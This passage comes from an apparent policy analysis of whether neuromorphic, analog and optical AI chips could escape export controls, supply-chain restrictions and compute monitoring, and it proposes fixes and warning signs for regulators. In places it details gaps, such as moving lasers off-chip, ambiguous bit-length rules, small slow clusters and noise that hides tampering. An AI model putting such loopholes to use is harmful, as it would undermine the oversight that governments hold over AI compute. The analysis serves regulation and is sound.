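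The rack also allows a better estimate of NorthPole's efficiency. The rack can run 18 copies of the 3-billion-weight model from the earlier test against GPUs, with each copy serving 28 users at about one token per millisecond per user. That comes to roughly 500,000 tokens per second, or 17 per second per watt. The earlier figure of 42 counted only the cards' power. An H100's figure would also fall if it included the rest of the server, so the ratio between the two may not change much. But Kashif and colleagues mention that the chips also ran at different precisions in that test, with NorthPole using 4-bit numbers throughout and the GPUs using 4-bit weights with 16-bit inputs.

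Size is a more serious limitation. NorthPole keeps the whole model, and the stored keys and values for every user's text, in on-chip memory, and each chip has 224 megabytes. A model with 120 billion weights therefore needs 440 cards in two racks. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up about 60 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of one H100, although a single GPU would serve it far more slowly. At the same ratio of cards to weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 3,700 cards.

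DeBole and colleagues answer that small models serve many businesses better. That may well be true, but frontier AI is a different market. The team still called the system a research prototype in November 2025. In August 2026 Modha announced that he was founder and chief executive of a start-up that has not yet disclosed its product.

Intel's Loihi, unlike TrueNorth, can adjust its connections while running. Intel used its successor, Loihi 2, to build Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, with room for 1.15 billion artificial neurons. The company cites results in processing video and audio, and hopes such machines will one day let language models learn continuously from new data. More than 200 organizations belong to Intel's neuromorphic research community. Intel calls Hala Point a research prototype and expected commercial products only "over the coming years".

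SpiNNaker connects a million small conventional processors through a network designed to carry spikes. In an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester says researchers use such systems both for AI tasks and for simulating parts of the brain. He adds that keeping memory next to the processors restricts which algorithms will run. The next version, SpiNNaker2, comes from SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden.

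*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, plots the number of neurons in each of these systems. The ETANN had 128, and the largest announced SpiNNaker2 machine has 5.2 billion, a 40-million-fold increase in about 35 years. Sales are still small. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* (2026) cites a market estimate of $28 million for neuromorphic sensing and computing in 2024. In late 2025, buyers were spending about that much on AI accelerators every hour.

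Forecasts have been far higher. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast of $556.6 million for neuromorphic chips alone by 2026, which would be 20 times the 2024 estimate for a broader market. Some commercial products do exist, but they are for sensors and other small devices. Jon Peddie Research's *Neuromorphic the other AI processor* credits the small firm BrainChip with the first, in 2021.

Adding TrueNorth, NorthPole, Loihi and SpiNNaker to the 20 older chips as failures would lower Laplace's estimate only from 4.5% to 3.8%. Counting them as failures may also be unfair, because their makers never launched them as mass-market products and some of the projects are still running. But IBM and Intel know their chips better than anyone, and for a decade neither considered them ready to sell in volume.

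### What 20 failures can establish

Twenty failures in a row are possible even if challengers have a fair chance of succeeding. If each chip independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. A true rate of 10% would produce 20 straight failures about 12% of the time.

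This calculation treats the chips as 20 separate experiments, but they had much in common. They all competed with the same rapidly improving desktop processors and ran networks that gained little from greater size. They also depended on a few small markets, such as character recognition. When many chips fail for the same reason, each failure after the first adds little information.

Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of cases, meaning the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. Nobody knows the right number for the 1990s, but the table shows how much it matters.

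| Effective number of independent failures | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |

If the effective number is 5, the record cannot rule out a success rate of 40%, but that doesn't make 40% likely. Laplace's estimate rises down the table because it starts from an average success rate of 50% and the lower rows have less evidence to reduce it. Few investors would give an unproven chip a 50% chance of becoming mainstream.

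If the starting estimate is instead 10%, weighted as one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, it falls to 6.7% after five independent failures and 3.3% after twenty. A range of about 3% to 7% for a typical challenger seems a fair reading of the record, but it depends heavily on the 10% starting point.

### The chance that any challenger succeeds

Governments need to know only whether any chip will succeed, not which one. If 30 challengers each have a 3% chance and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%. At 6% each, it would be 84%. So even if it is reasonable to dismiss each new announcement, it can be wrong to conclude that no challenger will ever succeed.

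Shared causes lower this figure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that conditions come to favor challengers in general, perhaps because mainstream chips stop improving or a new kind of model runs better on the challengers' chips. The table compares several ways of reaching the same average of 3% per chip.

| Assumption about 30 challengers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, 3% each | 60% |
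| 11% each in favorable conditions, 1% otherwise | 40% |
| 15% each in favorable conditions, none otherwise | 20% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 3% |

The expected number of successes is 0.9 in every row. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one success but makes successes more likely to come together. In the third row, favorable conditions would produce 4.5 successful chips on average. If that row is right, a regulator would most likely see no change for years, and might then face several new suppliers at once.

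Thirty is an illustrative number, and real projects vary greatly in money and talent. Counting every university prototype would exaggerate the chance of a success, since most will never reach production. Different versions of one idea also raise that chance much less than independent attempts would. If ten firms use the same kind of memory cell and it proves unreliable, all ten fail.

### What has changed since the 1990s

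Hammerstrom blamed weak demand in part on networks that did not scale. LeCun adds that, before the internet, large datasets existed for only a few tasks, that training a simple image network could take weeks, and that researchers had to write their own software from scratch. None of this is still true, and in 2019 LeCun reported that larger networks generally worked better. Asked whether they needed special hardware, his answer was "a resounding yes".

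This is the best reason to expect a higher success rate than in the 1990s, but GPUs and TPUs have already taken much of the opportunity. CNAPS competed with processors that Intel and others had designed for spreadsheets and databases, whereas a challenger today competes with chips built for neural networks. Mead notes that the H100 devotes nearly half of its dense-processing area to the matrix operations that neural networks need.

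Money is also far more plentiful. According to Hooker, developing a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years. The most advanced designs now cost more, but 30 projects at $80 million each would cost $2.4 billion, about 4% of what buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Investors can therefore finance many long shots, which raises the chance that one succeeds without improving the odds for any particular chip.

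Hooker also reports a rule of thumb that new hardware is worthwhile only if its use lasts more than three years. Matrix multiplication looks like a safe choice by that standard, but the computation around it is harder to predict. In 2019, LeCun expected most of the computation to remain convolution, which slides the same small set of weights across an image. He mentioned transformers, the networks behind today's language models, only as increasingly popular. A company that started designing a convolution chip that year would have finished just as language models were taking over. GPUs could switch to transformers because they were programmable.

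AI can now help design chips, a possibility Google's Jeff Dean raised in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). If AI halved a challenger's development time from 5 years to 2.5, a tenfold lead in performance per dollar would shrink to 3.6-fold by launch instead of 1.3-fold, assuming that mainstream chips kept doubling every 1.7 years. Mainstream chips could improve faster than that, since Nvidia can use the same tools. Challengers may gain more from AI that writes software, because a lack of software is their greatest disadvantage. But AI cannot do much to shorten the months a factory takes to make a chip, or the time it takes to find out whether a new memory cell lasts for years.

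That software gap remains wide. According to Kudithipudi and colleagues, neuromorphic developers still lack tools to optimize large models, convert a program from one chip to another, and manage it in a data center. A model written for one neuromorphic chip usually has to be reworked for another. Mainstream developers have had such tools for years and share a common format for exchanging models.

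### The optimists and the skeptics

Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for an "AlexNet moment", after which neuromorphic computing would spread as deep learning did. They argue that both fields went through long periods of limited success, and that the breakthrough could come on a small system, since AlexNet needed only two GPUs. They expect gains from learning rules that adjust each connection locally instead of passing errors back through the whole network, in addition to the energy saved by using spikes and keeping memory nearby.

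The comparison is imperfect because AlexNet ran on chips that shops were already selling to gamers, so anyone impressed by the result could repeat it within weeks. After a neuromorphic breakthrough, a manufacturer would first have to agree to make the hardware in volume. Kudithipudi and colleagues also acknowledge that neuromorphic computing has no mathematical proof that it would be faster at an important task. Such a proof helped quantum computing attract billions of dollars.

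Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik, of the neuromorphic chip company SynSense, argue in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (2025) that two old problems are close to being solved. Developers can now train spiking networks with standard open-source tools and the same gradient methods used for ordinary neural networks. Digital designs are also replacing analog ones, which makes it easier to put the same program on many chips.

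LeCun wrote in 2019 that no learning method for spiking networks came close to the accuracy of back-propagation, and that spiking circuits performed considerably worse than ordinary digital ones on realistic image networks. Better training methods weaken the first objection more than the second. They also keep developers dependent on GPUs, because most of the training runs on them.

LeCun's doubts about analog chips have held up better. An analog array needs a physical memory cell for every weight and cannot move the weights, so the hardware grows with the model. Denser memory, like the flash stack from IBM and Micron, reduces this problem but does not remove it. He also thought it unclear whether analog chips saved any power over digital ones, and later evidence suggests the answer depends heavily on how many users the competing GPU serves. But he wrote that hardware that responds only to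 activity may become worthwhile if future networks leave most of their neurons inactive.

Mead is more hopeful about analog inference. He estimates that a chip with all its weights stored in place could use 10,000 times less power than a digital equivalent. But he warns that noise builds up from layer to layer, that manufacturers have optimized their processes for digital circuits, and that programming each weight is slow. He also cites a 2011 analog array that used 1,000 times less energy than the best digital designs of the day. If digital efficiency has doubled every 2.1 years since, that lead would have shrunk to about sevenfold by 2026.

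The optimists' best evidence mostly concerns small devices that process signals continuously on little power. Neuromorphic chips could succeed in those devices and still be of no use for training a frontier model. The changes since the 1990s raise the odds mainly for digital accelerators with a large buyer, such as the TPU. For analog and spiking chips in data centers, 3% to 7% still seems a reasonable starting estimate, and it should be higher for a project with a working product, mature software and a committed customer.

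All these figures measure commercial success, not escape from control. They leave out state-funded chips for countries that cannot buy mainstream accelerators, so they may understate the risk of escape. In other respects they overstate it. The success of the GPU, the most successful challenger in the record, concentrated AI computing among a few suppliers that governments could regulate.

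## What chip controls measure, and how a new chip could fall outside them

Whether a new chip escapes control depends on what the controls measure, not on how well the chip sells. Export law rates a chip by its speed and size, while supply-chain controls depend on a few kinds of machines and materials. Searches for hidden data centers rely mostly on tracking electricity use and spending, and inspectors of declared data centers want to count operations. An unusual chip would affect each of these methods differently.

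### Entries for neural and optical hardware

Under American export law, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, assigns a code to each product on its Commerce Control List. Exporters look up the code to find out which destinations require a license.

For years, code 3A001.a.9 covered "neural network integrated circuits" of any speed. Read literally, it applied to Intel's ETANN, and today it would also apply to the neural-network circuits in an ordinary phone, which may be why it was removed. In the August 12, 2026 list, the code is marked only "Reserved."

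Code 4A004 still has three entries of the same kind, for systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers. They have no performance threshold either, so whether a chip is covered depends on how these terms are defined. A neural computer is defined as one that imitates neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Intel's Loihi adjusts its connections while running, so it probably qualifies. IBM's TrueNorth, which could not learn while running, and analog chips loaded with fixed weights probably do not.

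The list defines an optical computer as one that represents data with light and builds its logic from directly coupled optical devices. People could dispute whether this covers a chip that turns light back into electricity between steps. The list's definition of a systolic array computer excludes most of the hardware that engineers now call by that name, because it requires the user to control the flow of data at the level of single logic gates, which Google's TPU does not allow.

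The entry for optical signal-processing chips covers only those with the laser, the light detector and the waveguides (channels that carry the light) all on the chip, so a designer could avoid it by moving the laser off the chip. Fast analog-to-digital converters are also listed, and 8-bit ones are controlled above 1.3 billion samples per second. An in-memory chip might have 1,000 8-bit converters that each take 10 million samples per second, or 10 billion in total. But the threshold applies to the fastest single channel, unless the converters take turns sampling one signal, so this chip would be at 1/130 of the threshold.

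### How the rules rate an AI chip

The main entry for AI chips, 3A090, uses two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and b is the bit length of the longer of the two numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as separate operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives for any of them. The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters.

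| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) formally requires a license to export a chip in the higher tier to any country, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. A chip in the lower tier needs a license for a group of countries that includes China. Both tiers exempt a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. This exemption could help a neuromorphic company that advertises its chips for cameras and sensors.

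Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip has 814 square millimeters of silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4. Both are roughly 3.3 times the higher tier's thresholds.

The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the rules, performs 148 trillion such operations on the same area. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. So a chip can fall outside the definition without any unusual physics. But H20 buyers got less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so the threshold was costly even for those who obeyed it. The government can also restrict chips that fall below the threshold. In April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a license for export to China, without changing the published limits, and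 it began granting licenses that summer.

Neither formula includes energy, so a gain in energy efficiency alone doesn't change whether a chip is controlled. If Nvidia could make an H100 that ran on 0.7 watts instead of 700, its TPP and density would stay the same, and the same license requirement would apply.

Efficiency can still matter indirectly, because the thresholds apply to each chip separately. Katti and colleagues' figures imply that one Loihi 2 chip performs about 34 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of about 270, a sixth of the lowest threshold. It would take 117 of these chips to match the H100's peak in the same comparison. Heat usually limits how many small chips fit in a box, so a box can hold more of them if they are efficient. An older entry adds up the performance of all the processors in a computer, but it counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits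 or more, which neural networks rarely need.

TPP also understates the performance of chips that skip unnecessary work. If a chip can process both dense and sparse (mostly zero) matrices, the rules use its rate for dense ones. If 90% of a network's neurons are silent at any moment, a spiking chip that skips them could do the work of an ordinary chip with ten times its TPP. Such networks may not be able to match the best language models, however.

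### An analog chip under the same formula

The higher and lower tiers both cover circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A purely analog chip has none, but it could not run a language model alone, because attention and other steps still need digital circuits. The text is ambiguous about chips that combine analog and digital circuits. A maker could argue that only the digital part counts. Regulators could answer that the formula adds up all processing units on the chip, and that a note to the entry explicitly includes neural processors and in-memory processors. The regulators' argument seems stronger. A related entry for whole computers covers analog computers only if they contain a chip that meets the limits of 3A090.

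The bit length is harder to determine because a voltage or a light intensity has no bits. Suppose an analog chip performs 400 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 800 square millimeters of silicon. Its TPP is then 800 times the bit length, and its density, if all its silicon counts, equals the bit length. The table shows four possible ways to count the bits. FinFET transistors, common since about the 16-nanometer generation, have fins that rise from the silicon, while older planar transistors lie flat.

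| Basis for the bit length | Bits | TPP | With FinFET transistors | With planar transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the input converters | 8 | 6,400 | Higher tier | Higher tier |
| Memory cells with 16 levels, and inputs no finer | 4 | 3,200 | Lower tier | Unclear |
| Precision that remains after noise | 3 | 2,400 | Lower tier | Unclear |
| One-bit inputs and weights | 1 | 800 | Outside | Outside |

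The same chip could therefore be in any of three legal positions. The first row is probably the most natural reading, since the rule refers to the inputs of the multiplication, and an 8-bit converter supplies them. For analog-to-digital converters, the list uses the number of bits in the output and rejects the "effective number of bits", a measure that allows for noise. If regulators applied this precedent to analog accelerators, a company could not avoid the controls by pointing out how noisy its chip is.

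The "unclear" cells come from the definition of area, which counts only logic dies (pieces of silicon for processing rather than storage) with non-planar transistors. A chip made entirely on an older, planar process has a countable area of zero, so calculating its performance density would require dividing by zero. The drafters presumably wanted to exempt such chips unless they reached a TPP of 4,800. That made sense for digital chips, which are slow when made on old processes, but analog arrays depend less on small transistors. It is also unclear whether the die of a chip that calculates inside a memory array counts as logic.

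### How fast regulators can repair a definition

All these gaps are in the wording, and regulators have closed a similar one before. The original 3A090 of October 2022 applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then replaced the old criteria with simplified ones. The A100 and the A800 both have a TPP of 4,992, just above the new limit of 4,800.

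The corrected rule took effect on November 17, 2023, about 13 months after the original. Between the two rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 sets of comments on 78 topics and worked with its technical advisory committees on new parameters. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added fast memory to the controls in December 2024, and the bureau added new duties for chip factories a month later. This pace suggests that regulators could correct the definition within a year or two of noticing a serious analog chip.

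Buyers can accumulate a lot in that time. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it acted quickly in 2022 because it feared that a six-month delay would let Chinese firms stockpile parts and machines. But a stockpile matters less as the market grows. If the total computing power of chips sold each year keeps rising 2.5-fold annually, all the chips sold in the gap year would provide about 6% as much computing power as those sold three years later.

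For analog chips, the simplest changes would be to delete the word "digital", define bit length by the resolution of the chip's converters, and set a threshold for planar chips that does not depend on density. Regulators could also cover large numbers of small chips by adding up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment or machine. This would be more intrusive, because many harmless products contain several small processors.

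Regulators could also measure how fast a machine trains or runs a standard model. That would treat all designs alike and reveal gains that come from skipping operations. But such a test needs a working machine and mature software, whereas an exporter can calculate TPP from a datasheet before building anything. A seller could also ship slow software with the test machine and fast software later. Peak ratings are crude, but they are hard to manipulate this way.

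Each additional measure makes the controls harder to understand. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. A definition precise enough for every possible chip might be too complex for most exporters to apply correctly.

### Making a chip without the controlled supply chain

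Rewording the export controls cannot stop a country from making a chip at home. Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 performs 520 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP would be 8,320, well into the higher tier. But a Chinese firm that sells it to Chinese customers is not exporting anything from the United States, so the remaining controls are those on what the maker has to buy.

GPUs depend on three things that few firms can supply: advanced process nodes, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that delivers model weights fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip. The chips competing with GPUs need these three things in different proportions.

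| Challenger | Advanced process node | High-bandwidth memory | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital neuromorphic chip | Very useful | Unnecessary while the model fits on the chips | Less important, but needs many links between chips |
| Analog in-memory chip | Useful mainly for its digital circuits | Needed for long texts and many users | Useful for joining analog and digital parts |
| Optical processor | Unnecessary for waveguides, useful for the electronics | Usually needed to supply data | Needed to join lasers, optics and electronics |
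| Digital chip with memory stacked on top | Useful, but 14 nanometers can give a usable product | Replaced by the stack | Essential |

Optical parts can be made on old production lines because the wavelength of light determines their size. A silicon waveguide is typically a few hundred nanometers wide, so a 14-nanometer process would help little. Analog arrays also work on old lines, including the 180-nanometer process used for two systems mentioned earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts some know-how for general-purpose chips made at 130 nanometers or coarser with at most three layers of metal wiring, an exemption written when nobody expected frontier AI to run on such chips.

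The number of wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) that an analog effort would need depends on how densely its chips store weights. A standard wafer, 300 millimeters across, has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. At the 4.8 million weights per square millimeter that IBM and Micron achieved, a model with a trillion weights would fit on about three wafers, or six if half the silicon were faulty. At the density of IBM's earlier analog chips, it would need more than 200. At the higher density, a factory that processed 10,000 wafers a month could make enough chips in one month to hold well over a thousand copies of the model, even if half the silicon were faulty.

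That is a considerable change, and it weakens the assumption that only the most advanced factories matter for running large models. But the dense circuit depends on stacked flash memory instead of the newest transistors, so it replaces one difficult process with another. American rules also restrict equipment for making flash with 128 or more layers in China. The circuit's makers have tested it only with a network about 90,000 times smaller than a trillion-weight model.

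High-bandwidth memory is also hard to avoid completely. An array full of fixed weights has no room for the keys and values used in attention. Llama-3-8B stores 65,536 of these numbers per token. After 100,000 tokens, that is 6.6 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token. At 50 tokens per second, serving one user takes about 330 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Ten users would take up nearly all the memory bandwidth of an H100, even if the weights never moved. A machine that worked through long documents for many users would therefore probably need high-bandwidth memory, though one built for short questions could do without it.

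Entry 3A090.c therefore gives governments some influence over analog chips too. It covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not it follows the industry standard for high-bandwidth memory, so a different name alone would not exempt a new type of stacked memory.

Foreign factories are another point of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals with designers who order chips from firms such as TSMC. Under the resulting rules, a factory must presume that any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer belongs in the higher tier and is for data centers. An approved designer can overcome the presumption by certifying the chip's ratings. A factory or approved packaging firm can also overcome it if the finished chip has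 fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises from 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

Transistors can be counted whether a chip computes with digits, spikes or currents, so this rule is less tied to GPUs than TPP is. It is stricter for newer processes because they fit more transistors into the same area. At an illustrative density of 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimeters, much smaller than an H100. At 30 million per square millimeter, it would need 1,000 square millimeters, more than an H100. A big analog chip on a 14-nanometer process might therefore stay under the threshold, and a planar chip would not face the presumption at all.

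Escaping supply-chain controls looks most plausible for running models on analog hardware in a country that already has memory factories and cannot buy GPUs. It is much less plausible for training, because analog chips train models poorly and competing digital chips benefit from the same advanced manufacturing nodes as GPUs. Existing controls would therefore still limit training to much the same degree.

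### What a more efficient cluster would still reveal

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws 25 megawatts. The GPUs use 14 of them, at 700 watts each, and the rest of the servers and the network use the other 11. A more efficient chip reduces the 14 megawatts, but the other 11 fall only if engineers also redesign the rest of the servers and the network. The next table shows both cases and scales the same proportions up to a gigawatt, the size that the largest data centers are approaching.

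| Efficiency gain | 25 MW cluster, everything improves | 25 MW cluster, only the chips improve | 1 GW cluster, everything improves | 1 GW cluster, only the chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 MW | 12.4 MW | 100 MW | 496 MW |
| 100-fold | 250 kW | 11.1 MW | 10 MW | 446 MW |
| 1,000-fold | 25 kW | 11.0 MW | 1 MW | 441 MW |

Better chips alone can cut a cluster's total power use by a factor of only about 2.3, because the other components still draw power (Amdahl's law). In practice the reduction would be somewhat larger, since fans and voltage converters also use less power when the chips do. Hiding a gigawatt cluster in something like a large office building would require chips, network and memory together to become a thousand times more energy-efficient. With a tenfold gain, the site would still need its own large grid connection.

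A new chip could reduce a data center's size more easily than its power use. The silicon in 20,000 H100s covers only about 16 square meters, and most of a data center's bulk comes from supplying power and removing heat. With four eight-GPU servers per rack, 20,000 H100s fill 625 racks. IBM's NorthPole rack holds 288 cards and runs on 30 kilowatts. At that density, 20,000 chips would need about 70 racks, which fit in one large room. Chips that do less work than an H100, such as NorthPole or Loihi 2, would need a larger room because it would take more of them to match the H100s.

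Investigators could still detect purchases of a more power-efficient chip unless it also cost less for the same performance. At the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by the draft treaty's figures, 20,000 H100s cost about $625 million, and lower power consumption does not change that price. If the new chip also offered ten times as much performance per dollar, the same computing capacity would cost about $60 million, which a government could easily conceal and a private group might be able to.

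Chip fabrication can be hard to detect. By area, 20,000 H100 dies amount to about 230 wafers, a tiny order for a large factory, while a gigawatt cluster would need more than 9,000. But a new device usually requires special materials or process steps, so investigators could focus on the few production lines equipped to make it.

The project would also need chip designers, process engineers and people who can train large models. Recruiting them and developing a chip takes years. Many of the likely candidates publish, and if they stop, that can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals.

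A patient developer can hide without any new chip by using fewer chips for longer. Running at 40% of their peak, 20,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in about 15 days. A tenth as many would take five months and draw 2.5 megawatts, the same power as a full-size cluster that was ten times as efficient. Combining the five-month schedule with a hundredfold efficiency gain across the whole system would reduce the load to 25 kilowatts, about the average use of 20 American homes. Because the power savings from time and efficiency multiply, a moderate efficiency gain may help a slow project more than the table suggests.

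The usual reply is that the largest developers can adopt the new chip too and keep their lead. That works if the controls are meant to keep one country ahead of another, though it may fail for a few years if the leaders have just spent billions on GPUs and a state without GPUs has a strong reason to switch. It doesn't work if the controls are meant to prevent anyone from reaching a certain capability. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts. After a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, equipment with the same capacity would draw 112 watts, roughly as much as a desktop computer. Inspectors couldn't detect it by its electricity use, so they would have to track the chips themselves to enforce the limit.

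### Counting operations on unfamiliar hardware

Thresholds for training avoid some of these difficulties because they apply to a model rather than a chip. At three multiply-accumulates, or six operations, per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion training tokens on any hardware. An inspector who knows how large the model and its training data are can apply the threshold without understanding the chip.

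Often the inspector will not know these and must estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, or from the electricity bill. These estimates fail with unfamiliar hardware. On the assumptions above, 10²⁵ operations on H100s use nearly 9,000 megawatt-hours before cooling. A system a hundred times as efficient would use about 90 megawatt-hours, and an inspector who still applied the H100 conversion would estimate only 10²³ operations.

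The unit a law uses to measure computation can also leave a gap for new chips. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations, which it defines as operations on floating-point numbers, the format most computers use for fractions. An analog array computes with electrical currents, which are not numbers in any format, so a lawyer could argue that its operations don't count, though that argument probably wouldn't hold for long. The act also lets the European Commission consider training cost, time and energy, and adjust the thresholds when hardware becomes more efficient. The American rule on AI diffusion, which added a control on the weights of certain closed models, also used a threshold based on training operations, set at 10²⁶.

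With more unusual methods, it is unclear what to count. When researchers carry out the attention step by sending light through a resonator, the light does not perform a definite number of multiplications. One could count the operations a digital computer would need for the same result, but that number depends on how accurately the computer has to imitate the device. The count is also ambiguous for a spiking network. If nine tenths of its neurons are silent, the nominal count is ten times the number of operations performed. Regulators could use either count, provided they specify which before developers start training.

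Proposals for on-chip monitoring would only partly carry over to novel chips. Some rely on a secure serial number, a location check, or an operating license that expires. These require a digital controller and a way to communicate, which almost any data center chip would have. Proposals that infer the workload from its side effects are more likely to fail. A monitor that detects AI workloads by their heavy memory traffic would register little on an in-memory chip, because the weights do not move, and could classify a busy chip as idle.

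Traffic between chips may be a better sign of large-scale training. Chips that train a large model together must exchange results constantly, whether they compute with light, spikes or ordinary logic. An inspector could measure that traffic at the network switches without knowing much about the chips. A chip large enough to train a model alone would avoid this check, but no new kind of chip is close to doing that for a frontier model.

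Analog noise also complicates checks that repeat part of a declared computation. The checker has to accept small differences between the results, and a dishonest operator could try to hide changes inside that margin. A second analog chip is an imperfect reference because it has its own errors. A digital simulation of the noisy chip would be more controllable, but it would need GPUs and use some of the energy the analog chip saved. Checkers would probably have to compare statistics over many samples instead of individual results.

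Analog chips could be easier to monitor than GPUs in one respect. Training constantly rewrites an analog array's memory cells and inference does not, so a secure counter of write operations could distinguish the two. GPUs have no equally clear sign of training. A limit on writes could let an operator load a new model every week but not train one. The counter would also have to cover any attached digital circuits, because it would otherwise miss training that kept all the changing weights there.

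The best time to add such a meter is before a chip sells in large numbers. Unlike GPUs, a new kind of chip starts with no unmetered units in use. Suppose its makers install meters after the first year of sales, and the computing power they sell grows 2.5-fold each year. Three years later, chips without meters would provide only about 4% of that kind of chip's total computing power. Regulators would have to reach agreements with small companies whose chips will most likely fail, so most of this effort would be wasted. It would still cost far less than replacing the unmetered chips of a company that succeeded.

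## Signs that would indicate a genuine break

Most new chips will fail, so regulators need a way to recognize the few that warrant meters, new definitions or tighter controls. A genuine break here means a chip that supplies computing at the scale frontier AI needs and escapes current controls. The table lists nine tests, roughly in the order that evidence becomes available. They cover the first three links in the chain: a gain on whole tasks, a gain that lasts until the product ships, and use at scale. The fourth link, escape from the controls, needs separate signs because a chip could pass all nine tests and still be easy to control.

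| Test | Link | What passes | What often imitates a pass | 1990s hardware that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measured silicon | Whole task | A complete chip performs the task | One measured array, with the rest simulated | CNAPS's successor, never more than a partial design |
| 2. Whole-system energy at equal accuracy | Whole task | Power at the wall socket, with equally good answers | Energy for the arithmetic alone | Berkeley's analog hearing chips, with twice the error rate |
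| 3. Current rival with tuned software | Lasting gain | The newest accelerator, serving a realistic number of users | An old GPU, or a new one serving one user | CNAPS, whose thousandfold lead shrinks against a good workstation |
| 4. Large current model | Scale | A leading open model | A small model, or a simulation of a large one | ZISC, with 36 neurons per chip |
| 5. Training | Scale | A sizable model trained from scratch | Small additions to a model that GPUs trained | ETANN, which was awkward to train |
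| 6. Outside confirmation | Whole task and lasting gain | An independent team or audited benchmark gets the same result | Several articles about one press release | Ni1000, with published speeds from 10 to 25 billion operations per second |
| 7. Ordinary programmers | Scale | Outsiders move their own models to the chip | A library of models that the maker has already converted | CNAPS, which needed assembly language to run fast on irregular networks |
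| 8. Volume manufacture | Scale | Thousands of chips with consistent quality | A pilot run, or the best chip from a wafer | T0, built into about 50 research systems |
| 9. Repeat purchases | Lasting gain and scale | A frontier developer places a second large order | A trial order, or an order from an investor | Bell Labs' chips, which AT&T passed over for ordinary processors |

The last test, a repeat order, is the most convincing, because by then the developer has checked most of the others at its own expense. But it comes latest, when thousands of chips are already in use, so regulators have to act on weaker evidence than investors would like.

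### Measuring the right thing

A simulation includes only the problems its authors thought of, and measured results can be incomplete too. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists the best-documented results for hardware other than GPUs. Among them, Samsung memory chips that also calculate ran 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, but that result covers only the part of the work limited by memory. A 2.81-fold gain on a model with about 175 billion weights comes from a simulation. The review warns that the figures are not comparable with one another.

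Peak ratings are even less reliable. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) cites a case in which a chip's throughput was 20 times lower than its data sheet stated. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how designers can easily make a chip look efficient by running a simple network and not reporting its accuracy, or by building a chip that contains little except multipliers and not counting the energy used by external memory.

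MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, guards against both. *MLPerf Inference* usually requires a system to keep at least 99% of the accuracy of a 32-bit reference model, and it requires any power figure to cover the entire system, measured at the wall. Phi-4, the best of the large models in the analog results described earlier, kept only 97% of its digital score, though on a different test.

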